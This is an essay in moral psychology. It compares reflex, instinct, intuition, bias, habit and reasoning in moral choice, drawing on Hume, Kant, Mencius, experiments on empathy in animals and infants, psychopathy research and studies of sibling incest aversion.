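# Reflex, instinct, intuition, bias, habit and reason in moral choice

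## The mechanisms behind moral choice and the three questions about them

People make moral choices through several psychological mechanisms. Biology fixes some of them, experience builds others over years, and a few change within minutes. Philosophers and experimental psychologists both study what these mechanisms are and how they interact, in a field called moral psychology. Its oldest dispute is about the role of conscious reasoning. Some philosophers think reasoning governs the other mechanisms, or at least corrects them, while others think it mostly justifies judgments that the other mechanisms have already produced.

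### One choice, seven mechanisms

Suppose a man walking to work sees a woman stagger, cry out and fall on the pavement ahead of him. He can stop or walk on.

He probably flinches at the cry. The flinch is a reflex, an unlearned, automatic response to a particular stimulus, and it is over before he has any view about the woman. He may then feel drawn towards her, or feel an urge to avoid a stranger who might be ill or violent. If he inherited either urge, it is an instinct, an inherited disposition to want or avoid something, often adjusted by cues in early life. The Scottish philosopher David Hume listed benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children as instincts "originally implanted in our natures" in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

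The thought that he can't just leave her there may also come to him without any argument. An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. In *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (2008), the neuroscientist John Allman and the philosopher Jim Woodward work from a similar definition by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which adds that the judgment comes with a feeling of good or bad, liking or disliking.

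Her clothes or skin colour may bias his view of whether she needs help. A bias is a systematic pull on judgment by something that the person judging would, on reflection, call irrelevant. There is some evidence from similar cases. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Bystander CPR for Witnessed Cardiac Arrest* (Garcia, Spertus and colleagues, 2022) found that bystanders were less likely to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) to Black and Hispanic people in cardiac arrest than to White people, whatever the income or racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The registry covered about 110,000 arrests. In public places, 45.6% of Black and Hispanic people received bystander CPR, compared with 60.0% of White people, and at home the rates were 38.5% and 47.4%, according to DocWire News' *Likelihood of Receiving Lifesaving Bystander CPR May Be Associated With Your Race*.

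Bystanders at home are mostly relatives, who are unlikely to hold back because of skin colour, so something else, perhaps unequal access to first-aid training, probably explains much of the gap at home and may explain part of the gap in the street. Not every visible difference matters everywhere, either. In New Zealand, *Underuse of bystander defibrillation on females during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found bystander CPR rates of 75.7% for women and 77.3% for men, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

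A habit is a response acquired by repetition and triggered by its usual circumstances. An off-duty nurse may kneel and check the woman's breathing before deciding to do anything. A man who has stepped round people in doorways every morning for ten years may step round this woman too. Aristotle thought that people acquire even the virtues by practising them. A state of mind is a passing condition, such as hurry, hunger or a mood, that alters choice while it lasts. If the man is late for an interview, he may hardly notice the woman.

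Finally, he may reason. Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step thinking about what to do or how to judge, aimed at a well-supported answer. She may only be drunk, he thinks, but a drunk person can choke. Nobody else has a phone out, and if everyone waits for somebody else, no one will call. He knows no first aid, but a call takes two minutes, so he ought to make it.

These categories overlap. A bias can work through an intuition or a habit, and hurry harms moral choice by changing how the other mechanisms work. An onlooker who sees the man stop learns very little about which mechanism made him stop.

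### How fast a mechanism acts and how fast it changes

A mechanism can produce quick judgments after slow learning, so the seven don't divide neatly into quick, primitive ones and slow, sophisticated ones. Allman and Woodward retell a case of two nurses looking after a premature baby. The novice noticed that the baby was lethargic and that her temperature had dropped, but it was still in the normal range, and the nurse thought her stable. The experienced nurse saw mottled skin and a rounded belly, felt that the baby looked wrong, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby had the beginnings of sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The experienced nurse made her judgment at a glance, but she had learned to do so slowly, from many earlier babies whose test results showed her each time whether she had been right. Even so, she might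 have struggled to state the rule she was using.

Habits are triggered just as quickly, but they take time to form. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits such as flossing and exercise, with 2,601 participants. The two studies that gave medians reported 59 and 66 days, but individuals took from 4 to 335 days, and in one of the two only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. The reviewers rated most of the 20 studies as low in quality, and the findings on health habits may not apply to moral habits such as honesty.

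The row for habit below rests on those measurements. The other entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Mechanism | How fast it acts | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | A fraction of a second | Hardly at all, though repeated exposure may weaken it |
| Instinct | Moments after its cue appears | Over generations, with some setting in early life |
| Intuition | A moment | Anything from one session of practice to many years |
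| Bias | A moment, usually unnoticed | At once if it depends on how someone words a question; years if it comes from upbringing |
| Habit | A moment after its cue appears | About two months at the median, with a range of 4 to 335 days |
| State of mind | At once, for as long as it lasts | Minutes to hours |
| Reasoning | Seconds to days | A conclusion can change with one new fact; skill takes years |

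The wide range for intuition comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, which Allman and Woodward also describe. Players draw from several decks, some of which lose money overall despite occasional large wins. Ordinary players learn to avoid the bad decks well before they can say why, and skin sensors detect the aversion even earlier. An intuition can therefore form quickly when feedback is fast and clear. People seldom get such feedback on moral choices, which is one reason to expect moral intuitions to take longer to form and to be less reliable than a nurse's.

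### Cause, trust and what a machine would need

People often confuse three questions about these mechanisms. The first is which mechanism caused a given choice. Researchers can answer it, at least in part, with experiments that vary one thing, such as the victim's clothes or the walker's hurry, and check whether behaviour changes. The second is which mechanism deserves trust as a guide to choice. The third is which of the mechanisms a machine would need. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account in their own decisions.

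Answering the causal question does not settle the question of trust, because the concept of reasoning includes standards for doing it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which a person, responsibly guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. "Responsibly" and "well-supported" imply norms that permit some ways of thinking and forbid others, and people often break these norms. Even if a psychologist could prove that a chain of conscious thoughts caused the man to walk on (somebody will have called by now, I would only be in the way, she is probably drunk), the proof would not show whether he had reasoned well.

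Conversely, the fact that the expert nurse acted on intuition doesn't mean she should have distrusted it. Sometimes a person shouldn't deliberate at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emergency in which a driver should simply drive. Similarly, if the woman on the pavement has no pulse, a man who stands there weighing considerations is already making a mistake.

Findings about what caused a judgment can still affect how much we should trust it, but only when combined with a further premise. A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. Suppose the man discovers that he took the woman for a drunk because of her skin colour. He now has good reason to doubt his judgment, but that reason depends on the premise that skin colour has no bearing on whether someone is drunk or ill. The experiment on him did not establish that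 premise, which is already part of what we mean when we call the influence a "bias".

Philosophers disagree widely about how much to trust intuition. Peter Singer has treated moral intuitions as little more than a store of misinformation and prejudice, while Frances Kamm comes close to requiring that a moral theory agree with them. Allman and Woodward ask what information an intuitive response carries and what people would lose by ignoring it, rather than defending or condemning intuition as a whole. These seem to be better questions, and they apply to machines too. Nobody would build the walker's lateness into a machine. His unease at leaving her might be worth building in, if it reflects something he has learned about people that no designer could write down as a rule. Even then, the machine would need the information rather than the unease, and might get it another way.

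### Hume and Kant on whether reason can move anyone

All of this assumes that reasoning can change what people do. Hume argued that reason alone cannot. He thought there was no combat between reason and passion, although earlier philosophers had described one and urged people to side with reason.

On his account, we use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to work out causes and effects from experience. Neither is enough to make us act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. The man in the street may know that a phone call would bring an ambulance, but knowing this won't move him to call if he cares nothing for the woman or for what others will think of him. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it towards the means.

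It follows that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions". He also gave a different type of argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* calls the Representation Argument. Only something that represents something else, as a belief represents a fact, can be true or false. A passion, whether anger or thirst, represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with truth, and reason deals only with truth. When people call a fear unreasonable, they mean that it rests on a false belief or leads to useless measures, and the fault lies in the belief. Scholars still dispute whether this argument works.

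But people do seem to overcome urges by thinking. Hume attributed this to calm passions, desires such as benevolence that people mistake for reason because they feel them so faintly. On this view, if the man is desperate to hurry on but stops anyway, his benevolence was stronger than his impatience, even though he felt it less. The reply is clever but perhaps too convenient, because it lets Hume attribute any apparent case of reason overcoming desire to a calm passion, and on his own account people cannot tell reason from calm passions by introspection.

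The card game offers Hume some support. Players with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps process emotion, lacked the usual skin response and kept drawing from the bad decks. Allman and Woodward note that some did so even after they knew they were losing money. Hume would predict that this knowledge, without feeling, would not stop them. But brain damage can disrupt more than feeling, and losing at cards is quite different from breaking a duty.

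Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, turned the claim about motivation into one about morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the Influence Argument and lays it out as follows:

1. Moral distinctions can influence human actions.
2. Reason alone cannot influence human actions.
3. Therefore, moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

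The word "alone" matters because Hume thought people use reason to find out the facts, but must then respond to them with a feeling of approval or disapproval. His position is a form of sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment rests on feeling. The rival view, rationalism, holds that moral judgment comes chiefly from reasoning or sensitivity to reasons. In Hume's day, Samuel Clarke held a stronger version, that the rationality of right actions itself obliges people to perform them.

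Hume argued against rationalists who held that wrongness consists in relations that reason can discover. He gave the example of a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree. The relation is the same as in the murder of a parent, he argued, yet nobody blames the sapling. He answered the objection that a murderer has a will by saying that the will is only a different cause of the same relation. A rationalist need not accept that answer, because the murderer knows whom he is killing and could have done otherwise, and these seem to be just the kind of facts a reasoned verdict would depend on.

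The Influence Argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some philosophers deny the first premise because they think a person can sincerely judge that he ought to do something without feeling any pull to do it. Michael Huemer argues against the second in *Moral Motivation*, claiming that reason sometimes produces moral judgments that can motivate people independently of their desires.

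Immanuel Kant, the most influential of the rationalists, also held this position. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that pure reason "is practical of itself alone". His best illustration, in *Groundwork* (1785), is a man who has always enjoyed helping people, until his own grief extinguishes his sympathy. He still helps because it is his duty, and Kant held that his helping has genuine moral worth only now. On the pavement, this man would stop for the woman even though he felt nothing for her.

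Hume would reply that some calm passion must move the man to stop. Kant accepted that the dutiful person feels respect for the moral law, but he held that this feeling is "self-effected through a concept of reason", meaning that recognition of the law comes first and produces it. Both philosophers can therefore allow that a feeling is present when the man stops. They disagree about the order of causes, and a record of what he felt at that moment would not settle the disagreement.

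Kant also asked his readers to imagine a man whose ruler orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone honourable. Kant thought that the man may not be sure he would refuse, but must admit that he could, which he knows because he knows that he ought to. The example captures how people think about duty, but it is weak evidence about motives, since judging that refusal is possible does not show what would cause it. Kant himself conceded that experience can never establish with certainty that even one action came from duty alone, because some hidden self-love may always lie behind it. Experiments can test only more modest claims, such as whether arguments change what people go on to do.

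The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume used it very narrowly, and he said much in favour of reasoning in the broader sense of responsible thinking about what to do. The rest of the disagreement bears on machines. If Hume is right, a purely rational being without feelings could not tell virtue from vice, so a designer who agrees with him has to decide whether a programmed goal can take the place of a passion. Kant held that the moral law applies to every being that has reason and a will, human or not, which leaves a designer who accepts his view to say what would count as a will.

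### Verdicts from outcomes and verdicts from duties

Moral judgments also differ in what they are based on. Suppose a woman needs money tonight for her brother's medicine. The only person who can lend it is a rich acquaintance, who wants a promise of repayment within the month. She knows she will never be able to repay him. He would hardly miss the money and would blame the default on bad luck.

A consequentialist judgment favours the act with the best overall outcome, which here is probably making the promise. A deontological judgment rests on a duty, right or prohibition, even when breaking it would bring a better outcome, and on this view she should not lie. Kant used a false promise as an example and rejected it by asking whether he could will that everyone in difficulty should make one. He separated that question from whether the lie would be prudent. Prudence concerns only the liar's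 own advantage, whereas a consequentialist also counts the effects on the brother, the lender and anyone whose trust in promises might suffer. If the loss of trust were large enough, a consequentialist would forbid the lie too. Consequentialist and deontological judgments differ in their grounds, but they can reach the same verdict.

The terms "deontological" and "consequentialist" do not describe the mechanism behind a moral choice. A woman might refuse to lie from a childhood habit of honesty, from an intuition she cannot explain, or after an hour's thought. Kant made a similar point with a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because fair dealing is good for trade. His customers get honest service but cannot see his reason. The best-known dual-process theory of moral judgment holds that a fast automatic process and a slow controlled one can conflict. It links deontological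 verdicts to the fast process and consequentialist verdicts to the slow one. That link needs its own evidence because the definitions of the terms do not imply it.

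## Reflex: recoiling from another's distress

The man on the pavement flinched for a moment at the woman's cry, but the discomfort behind such a flinch can keep an animal from its food for days. The psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues Stanley Wechkin and William Terris reported the classic case in *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (1964). They taught monkeys to get food by pulling two chains. Then they put another monkey in view and wired one chain so that pulling it still brought food but also gave the second monkey an electric shock.

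Ten of the fifteen monkeys came to prefer the harmless chain, although this meant losing about half their food. Two others stopped pulling either chain after seeing a shock, one for five days and the other for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to avoid giving shocks if they knew the other animal or had felt the shock themselves. Age, sex and rank made no significant difference.

The reflex is presumably the monkey's alarm at seeing another monkey jerk in pain. The monkey then learns that pulling the chain brings on this alarm, so it avoids the chain. Going hungry for twelve days is a result of that learning, not a reflex.

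Rats do something similar. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* describes Russell Church's finding that rats stopped pressing a lever for food when it also shocked a neighbouring rat. Their restraint has limits. *Exploring rodent prosociality* reviews a 2020 experiment in which rats moved away from a lever that shocked another rat when a harmless lever gave the same amount of food. They did so less when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018), rats held back when a sound signalled a shock to another rat, but they did so significantly more often when it signalled a shock to themselves.

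### Concern or discomfort

A monkey that avoids the chain that shocks another monkey may care about that monkey, or it may just dislike the sight of convulsions, as it might dislike a glaring light. Masserman's experiment can't separate these motives, because pulling the harmless chain spares one monkey the shock and the other the sight of it.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, thought that in humans the concern is real. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted the parents' favour or the neighbours' praise. In D. C. Lau's translation, he also rules out dislike of the child's cry, which is much the same explanation as the glaring light. Other translators take that phrase to be about getting a bad reputation. He called the feeling the sprout of benevolence, which everyone has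 but must cultivate.

Mencius relied on his readers' sense of how they would react, which is weak evidence, but his example is a good one. A child crawling towards a well may be perfectly happy, so the onlooker has no cries to escape and is alarmed by a fall that hasn't happened yet. Anticipating the fall requires some understanding of wells and children, so the alarm is more than a reflex. Mencius claimed only that everyone would feel it, not that everyone would run to help.

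One way to separate the motives is to let the onlooker leave. Leaving can help someone who only wants to stop feeling bad, but it does nothing for the victim. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Students watched a woman who they believed was receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Those who thought her very different from themselves mostly left if leaving was easy. Those who thought her similar mostly volunteered, even when leaving was easy. Both motives therefore seem to exist in adults, though a sceptic can say that the volunteers were avoiding the guilt they would have felt after leaving. The monkeys could not leave, and nobody knows how many would have done so if they could.

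### Newborns who cry at crying

If concern for others were inborn, newborns might show some trace of it. In 1971 Marvin Simner played recordings to three-day-old babies and found that they cried more at the cry of another newborn than at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older baby. Other researchers have repeated the finding many times, and psychologists came to treat the crying as emotional contagion, or catching another's feeling, and as an early basis for empathy.

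The weaker response to older babies is hard to explain on this reading, because an older baby's cry expresses distress too. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017), in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?*, argued that newborns may be reacting to the sound of a cry rather than any emotion in it. Sounds can be unpleasant without expressing anything. Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019), in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, cite a study in which adults rated the unpleasantness of sounds from 0 to 9, giving a knife scraping on a bottle 8.10 and a baby's cry 5.92.

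Ruffman's group then showed videos to 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults. The adults looked sadder when they watched a crying baby than during any other video. The toddlers looked slightly sad, but no sadder than when they watched a calm baby accompanied by white noise. Toddlers are not much more responsive in their usual surroundings. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that observers saw children under three mostly show indifference when a classmate cried.

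The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests instead that newborns learn to be distressed by crying. A baby hears itself cry whenever it is in distress, and within days it may associate the sound with the feeling. Another newborn's cry sounds much like its own and so sets off the distress, while an older baby's cry sounds different and has less effect. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, Heyes points to some evidence from Simner that newborns cry even more at recordings of their own crying, which would be odd if the response had evolved for noticing other people. A later study found the reverse. Heyes replies that those babies had heard their own cries only 30 seconds before the test, so the other baby's cry was more novel. She may be right, but her account can then fit either result. Rodents provide better support, because they freeze when they see another animal being shocked only if they have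 been shocked themselves. Her account would also explain why Masserman's monkeys held out more if they had felt the shock.

If Heyes is right, contagious crying is not a reflex in the strict sense, because babies learn it, though very early and without anyone teaching them.

The best recent evidence that the emotion in a cry matters comes from older babies. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) tested 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. They played the babies crying, laughing, babbling and an artificial siren with the loudness pattern of a cry, and used a thermal camera to measure nose temperature, which changes with emotional arousal. Nose temperature changed more in response to crying than to the siren or babbling, and the babies behaved more negatively when they heard crying than when they heard the siren. These results count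 against the idea that babies only dislike the noise. But the siren didn't reproduce every acoustic feature of a cry, and laughter changed nose temperature about as much as crying did, so the temperature change shows arousal but not necessarily sadness. The results also don't refute Heyes, since ten-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn the response.

A baby who cries on hearing another baby cry might still have no opinion about whoever caused the distress. For years the best evidence that babies form such opinions was a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a character try and fail to climb a hill, with one figure pushing it up and another pushing it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats infant experiments on a large scale, ran the test again with standard materials. *Infants’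 Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results for 567 babies from 37 laboratories. Some of them saw a control version, in which the figures pushed a lifeless object up or down. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The preference may be weaker than the first experiment suggested, or develop later, or not exist. The result doesn't cast doubt on contagious crying, but it removes much of the reason for thinking that moral evaluation develops alongside it.

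### Pretend violence

Adults seem to feel some discomfort at violent acts even when they know the acts are harmless. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked one group of their 108 volunteers to carry out five acts of fake violence. The volunteers hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that nobody would be hurt. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third performed similar movements without the violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

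The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when small blood vessels tighten under stress. As people waited for the first act to begin, it rose by an average of 75 units in those about to commit the fake violence, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in those about to do harmless tasks.

Cushman's team reasoned that if people were upset only by the thought of a victim's pain, watching a harmful act should be as stressful as performing it. Performing it was more stressful, so they concluded that some of the aversion must be to the act itself. The argument is good but not conclusive. Firing a toy gun into a stranger's face is more embarrassing than cutting a cardboard loaf, and embarrassment may also tighten blood vessels. The performers and the watchers reported equally bad moods afterwards, and the team had to exclude 33 people from the bodily measurements because of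 faulty equipment and other problems.

The aversion may affect moral judgment. People with stronger stress responses were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, with a correlation of −0.32 across five dilemmas. In an earlier experiment by the same team, stress during mental arithmetic predicted how acceptable people rated pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat, but not their yes-or-no answers about whether it was acceptable. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people also use this aversion when they condemn others, so that an act they would hate to perform seems wrong for anyone. How people acquire the aversion is a question about habit.

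### From a feeling to a verdict

Adam Smith began *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with reactions of this kind, observing that when we see a blow about to fall on someone's leg, we draw back our own. He distinguished this shared flinch from moral judgment. We judge another person's reaction, he thought, by imagining ourselves in his situation, and we approve of it if it matches what we then feel. A man who howls over a scratch gets little sympathy, because a spectator who imagines the scratch does not feel like howling. When our own interests or friendships distort the comparison, Smith tells us to ask what an impartial spectator would feel.

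The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives feeling a smaller role. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), he argues that judging that hitting people is wrong requires both a learned rule against harming others and the feeling that suffering provokes. The feeling can't be enough by itself, because earthquake victims distress us but nobody thinks the earthquake did wrong. A rule without the feeling is more like a rule of etiquette, which people accept but would happily see changed. Together, the rule and the feeling produce a prohibition that seems serious and that no authority can lift.

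Nichols tested this on rules of etiquette. If feeling gives a rule its force, people should treat a rule of etiquette backed by disgust like a moral rule. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his water glass before drinking from it. They thought this worse than ordinary rudeness, and most said it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. People who were easily disgusted took a stricter view. This is clever support for the claim that feeling strengthens rules, but it also suggests that feeling can give moral force to a rule that hardly deserves it.

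### Psychopaths and the missing brake

Nichols drew on work by the psychologist James Blair. Some animals break off an attack when the opponent shows submission, and Blair proposed that humans have a similar brake, triggered by signs of distress. When a child hits another child, the victim's crying triggers the brake, and after many such episodes the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant in itself. Blair suggested that psychopaths lack the brake. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness and little guilt or empathy.

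Blair's test, published in 1995, used a distinction that even three-year-olds make. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. If psychopaths had learned the rules without the feeling, they should treat hitting like talking in class. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. The psychopaths did fail to separate the two kinds of act, but they tended to say that none of the acts he asked about would be acceptable, whoever permitted them. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they believed.

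Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 offenders in advance how many of the acts were wrong only by convention, so that condemning every act would no longer make them look good. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts.

Studies of psychopathy that use moral dilemmas have had mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports a very robust link between psychopathic traits and weaker sensitivity to moral norms, but a link with weaker sensitivity to consequences only in some samples. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) notes that several studies using standard dilemmas found no impairment in judgments about harming victims, and argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles rather than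 responses to distress. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found the difference its title describes, but the choices were imaginary.

Blair's idea has held up in part, but the claim that people who do not recoil from another's distress cannot tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention looks doubtful. It is more plausible that they know the rules but care less about keeping them, as Hume would have expected of knowledge without feeling.

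### Whether empathy is a bad guide

Masserman's monkeys gave up more for monkeys they knew, and humans show similar favoritism. Paul Bloom, one of the psychologists behind the original helper experiment, argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings makes moral choices worse. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person, usually someone near or appealing, and leaves the rest in the dark. One of his examples is another experiment by Batson's group, in which people heard about a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Most of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her ahead of children who needed the treatment more, while most of those asked to stay objective did not.

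The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further in a 2011 article, also called *Against Empathy*. He argues that moral judgment doesn't need empathy. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone's pain, and anger or guilt often moves them to act when empathy does not.

Smith had already conceded much of this. He imagined a man who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save his finger. Smith thought fellow feeling was too weak to explain his horror and credited "reason, principle, conscience". On this view, the partiality of sympathy is a reason to correct it rather than do without it.

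Heyes replies instead that if people learn to match each other's emotions, evolution has not fixed whose emotions they match, and new experience can lead them to match those of more people. But experience can also do harm. In an experiment she describes, 16 trials of pairing another person's distress with something pleasant left adults indifferent to that person's feelings, or even gave them "sadistic" reactions.

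The two sides are closer than Bloom's title suggests, because he recommends compassion, by which he means caring about someone's welfare without sharing their pain. Doctors may be an example. Heyes cites a study in which physicians' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain, within 110 milliseconds, and a patient may well prefer a surgeon who doesn't wince. Bloom has a strong case against letting felt distress decide who gets help, but a weaker one against relying on it to notice that someone needs help. Prinz's example of the tax evader doesn't show that anger would make people notice this equally well.

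### A motive without a rule or a scope

Recoiling from another's distress gives a person or a monkey a motive to stop whatever is causing it, but no rule for when stopping is right. A child may scream as loudly at a vaccination as at a slap, and a nurse who acted only on her discomfort would put the needle down. To tell the two cases apart, she needs either Nichols's learned rule or some reasoning about what the needle is for.

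The reach of the recoil also depends on what happens to be in front of someone. Mencius told a story about King Xuan of Qi, who saw an ox on its way to be sacrificed, could not bear its frightened look, and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was stingy. Mencius told him that he had seen the ox but not the sheep, and that a king who could pity an ox could also pity his people, whose suffering was out of his sight. Mencius was advising him to extend the feeling, and the king would have had to think to do that.

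Cushman and colleagues describe modern ways of causing harm that may provoke no recoil. Signing an order for torture, or pressing the button that releases a bomb, does far more harm than hitting a plastic pipe with a hammer, but the movements are those of ordinary office work.

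## Instinct: the aversion to sex between siblings

Unlike a flinch, which is over in a second, an instinct can respond to cues in early childhood and still shape what a person wants twenty years later. One much-studied human example is that people usually lack sexual interest in their brothers and sisters. This is also the standard example of an instinct that supposedly became a moral rule.

The Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in *The History of Human Marriage* (1891) that people who live closely together in their early years have an "innate aversion" to sex with each other. The children of close relatives are more likely to be sickly, because both parents may pass on the same harmful gene. Westermarck knew nothing of genes, but he reasoned that ancestors who avoided inbreeding would have outlasted those who did not. He thought an instinct could not detect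 kinship directly, so it had to depend on familiarity. His second claim was that people who share this aversion come to disapprove of incest in others and make customs and laws against it. The sociologists Shor and Simchai treat the two claims separately in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), because the first could be true even if the second is false.

Sigmund Freud, by contrast, thought that people's first desires are incestuous and that society needs the taboo to suppress them. Neither he nor his followers produced convincing evidence for this, but his view raises the question of why anyone would forbid what hardly anyone wants to do. Westermarck answered that laws also forbid other acts that disgust most people and tempt few, such as sex with animals.

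### How a child could detect a sibling

If Westermarck was right, a child must have some way to recognize whom to treat as a sibling. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people unconsciously use two cues to estimate how closely related they are to each person they know well. The better cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who among our ancestors was very probably a brother or sister. A younger child cannot have seen his mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, so he must rely on how many years they lived together while their parents looked after them. A high estimate makes a person more willing to help the sibling and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them.

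Lieberman's team argued that these cues must be inborn, because a child could learn which signs go with kinship only if she already knew who her kin were.

More than 600 people answered the team's questions about their families. Among those who had not seen their mother care for a sibling as a newborn, people who had lived with that sibling longer helped them more, felt more disgust at the idea of sex with them and condemned sibling incest more strongly. Among those who had seen this, years of living together predicted none of these things. In 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling, seeing the mother care for the baby had a correlation of 0.32 with helping, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was still 0.22 after the researchers allowed for years together. Years together had a correlation of 0.24 with helping, which fell to 0.04 after the researchers allowed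 for seeing the mother care for the baby.

This is good evidence because the theory predicted an unusual pattern, in which one cue makes the other irrelevant. A vaguer theory, such as that close families produce both kindness and propriety, would not predict it. But only about 16% of the older siblings lacked the maternal cue, so the evidence depends heavily on a small group who may have differed from the rest in other ways. Studies in several places, including Belgium, Argentina and Dominica, have since supported the role of both cues in help between siblings.

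### Couples who grew up together

Siblings also grow up under the incest taboo, and their aversion might come from that. To separate the effect of the taboo from the effect of growing up together, researchers have looked for unrelated children who were raised like siblings.

In northern Taiwan, some families used to adopt a young girl and raise her to marry their son. In a study of more than 14,000 marriages, the anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the bride and groom first met on their wedding day. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages were about two and a half times as likely to end in divorce. Among minor marriages, couples had fewer children and divorced more often if the girl was younger when she arrived.

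Critics reply that families often treated these girls harshly and that neighbours looked down on such marriages. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, adds another critic's point that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only when the time came to marry, so the marriage forced them to break the ordinary taboo. But the philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, notes that Wolf found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction when the husband was at least nine years older than the bride. This favours Westermarck, because harsh treatment and low status should have spoiled those marriages too. The finding also fits poorly with Lieberman's theory, since a nine-year-old who watches his mother bring up a baby girl would seem to get the stronger of the two cues.

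Justine McCabe found a similar pattern in a Lebanese village, where some men married cousins they had grown up with. These couples had 23% fewer children than other couples and four times the divorce rate. But Shor and Simchai point out that marriages between people raised together still produced more than four children on average in both Taiwan and Lebanon, which suggests weaker desire rather than disgust.

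The most famous case is the Israeli kibbutz, a collective community where, until about the 1980s, children of the same age ate, washed and slept together in a children's house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of second-generation adults. The abstract of his 1971 paper, which PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* reproduces, reports no marriages within a peer group. Later accounts give 14, although none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. Marriage records are also poor evidence about desire, because most of these people went into the army after school and met many others there. Shor also cites a reanalysis by John Hartung, who found that marriages within peer groups were about as common as expected given the number of other partners available.

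Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had lived in the communal system from birth until at least the age of six. A third reported strong attraction to at least one peer, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Most of the others had been indifferent, and only two described aversion. Yet only three had had full consensual sex with a peer. Half of the 60 said they had not wanted to damage the unity of the group, and a quarter mentioned fear of rejection.

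The interviewees may have tried to please the interviewers, and anyone attracted to even one classmate out of six or seven was counted as attracted. Other critics objected that many interviewees had grown up when kibbutz children already spent more time at home. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, replied that they had included only people who slept in the children's house for at least their first six years. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel then surveyed 49 adults from kibbutzim. On average, the men reported mild aversion, which was stronger towards peers they had lived with for longer. According to Shor, the women were more attracted to peers they had lived with for longer.

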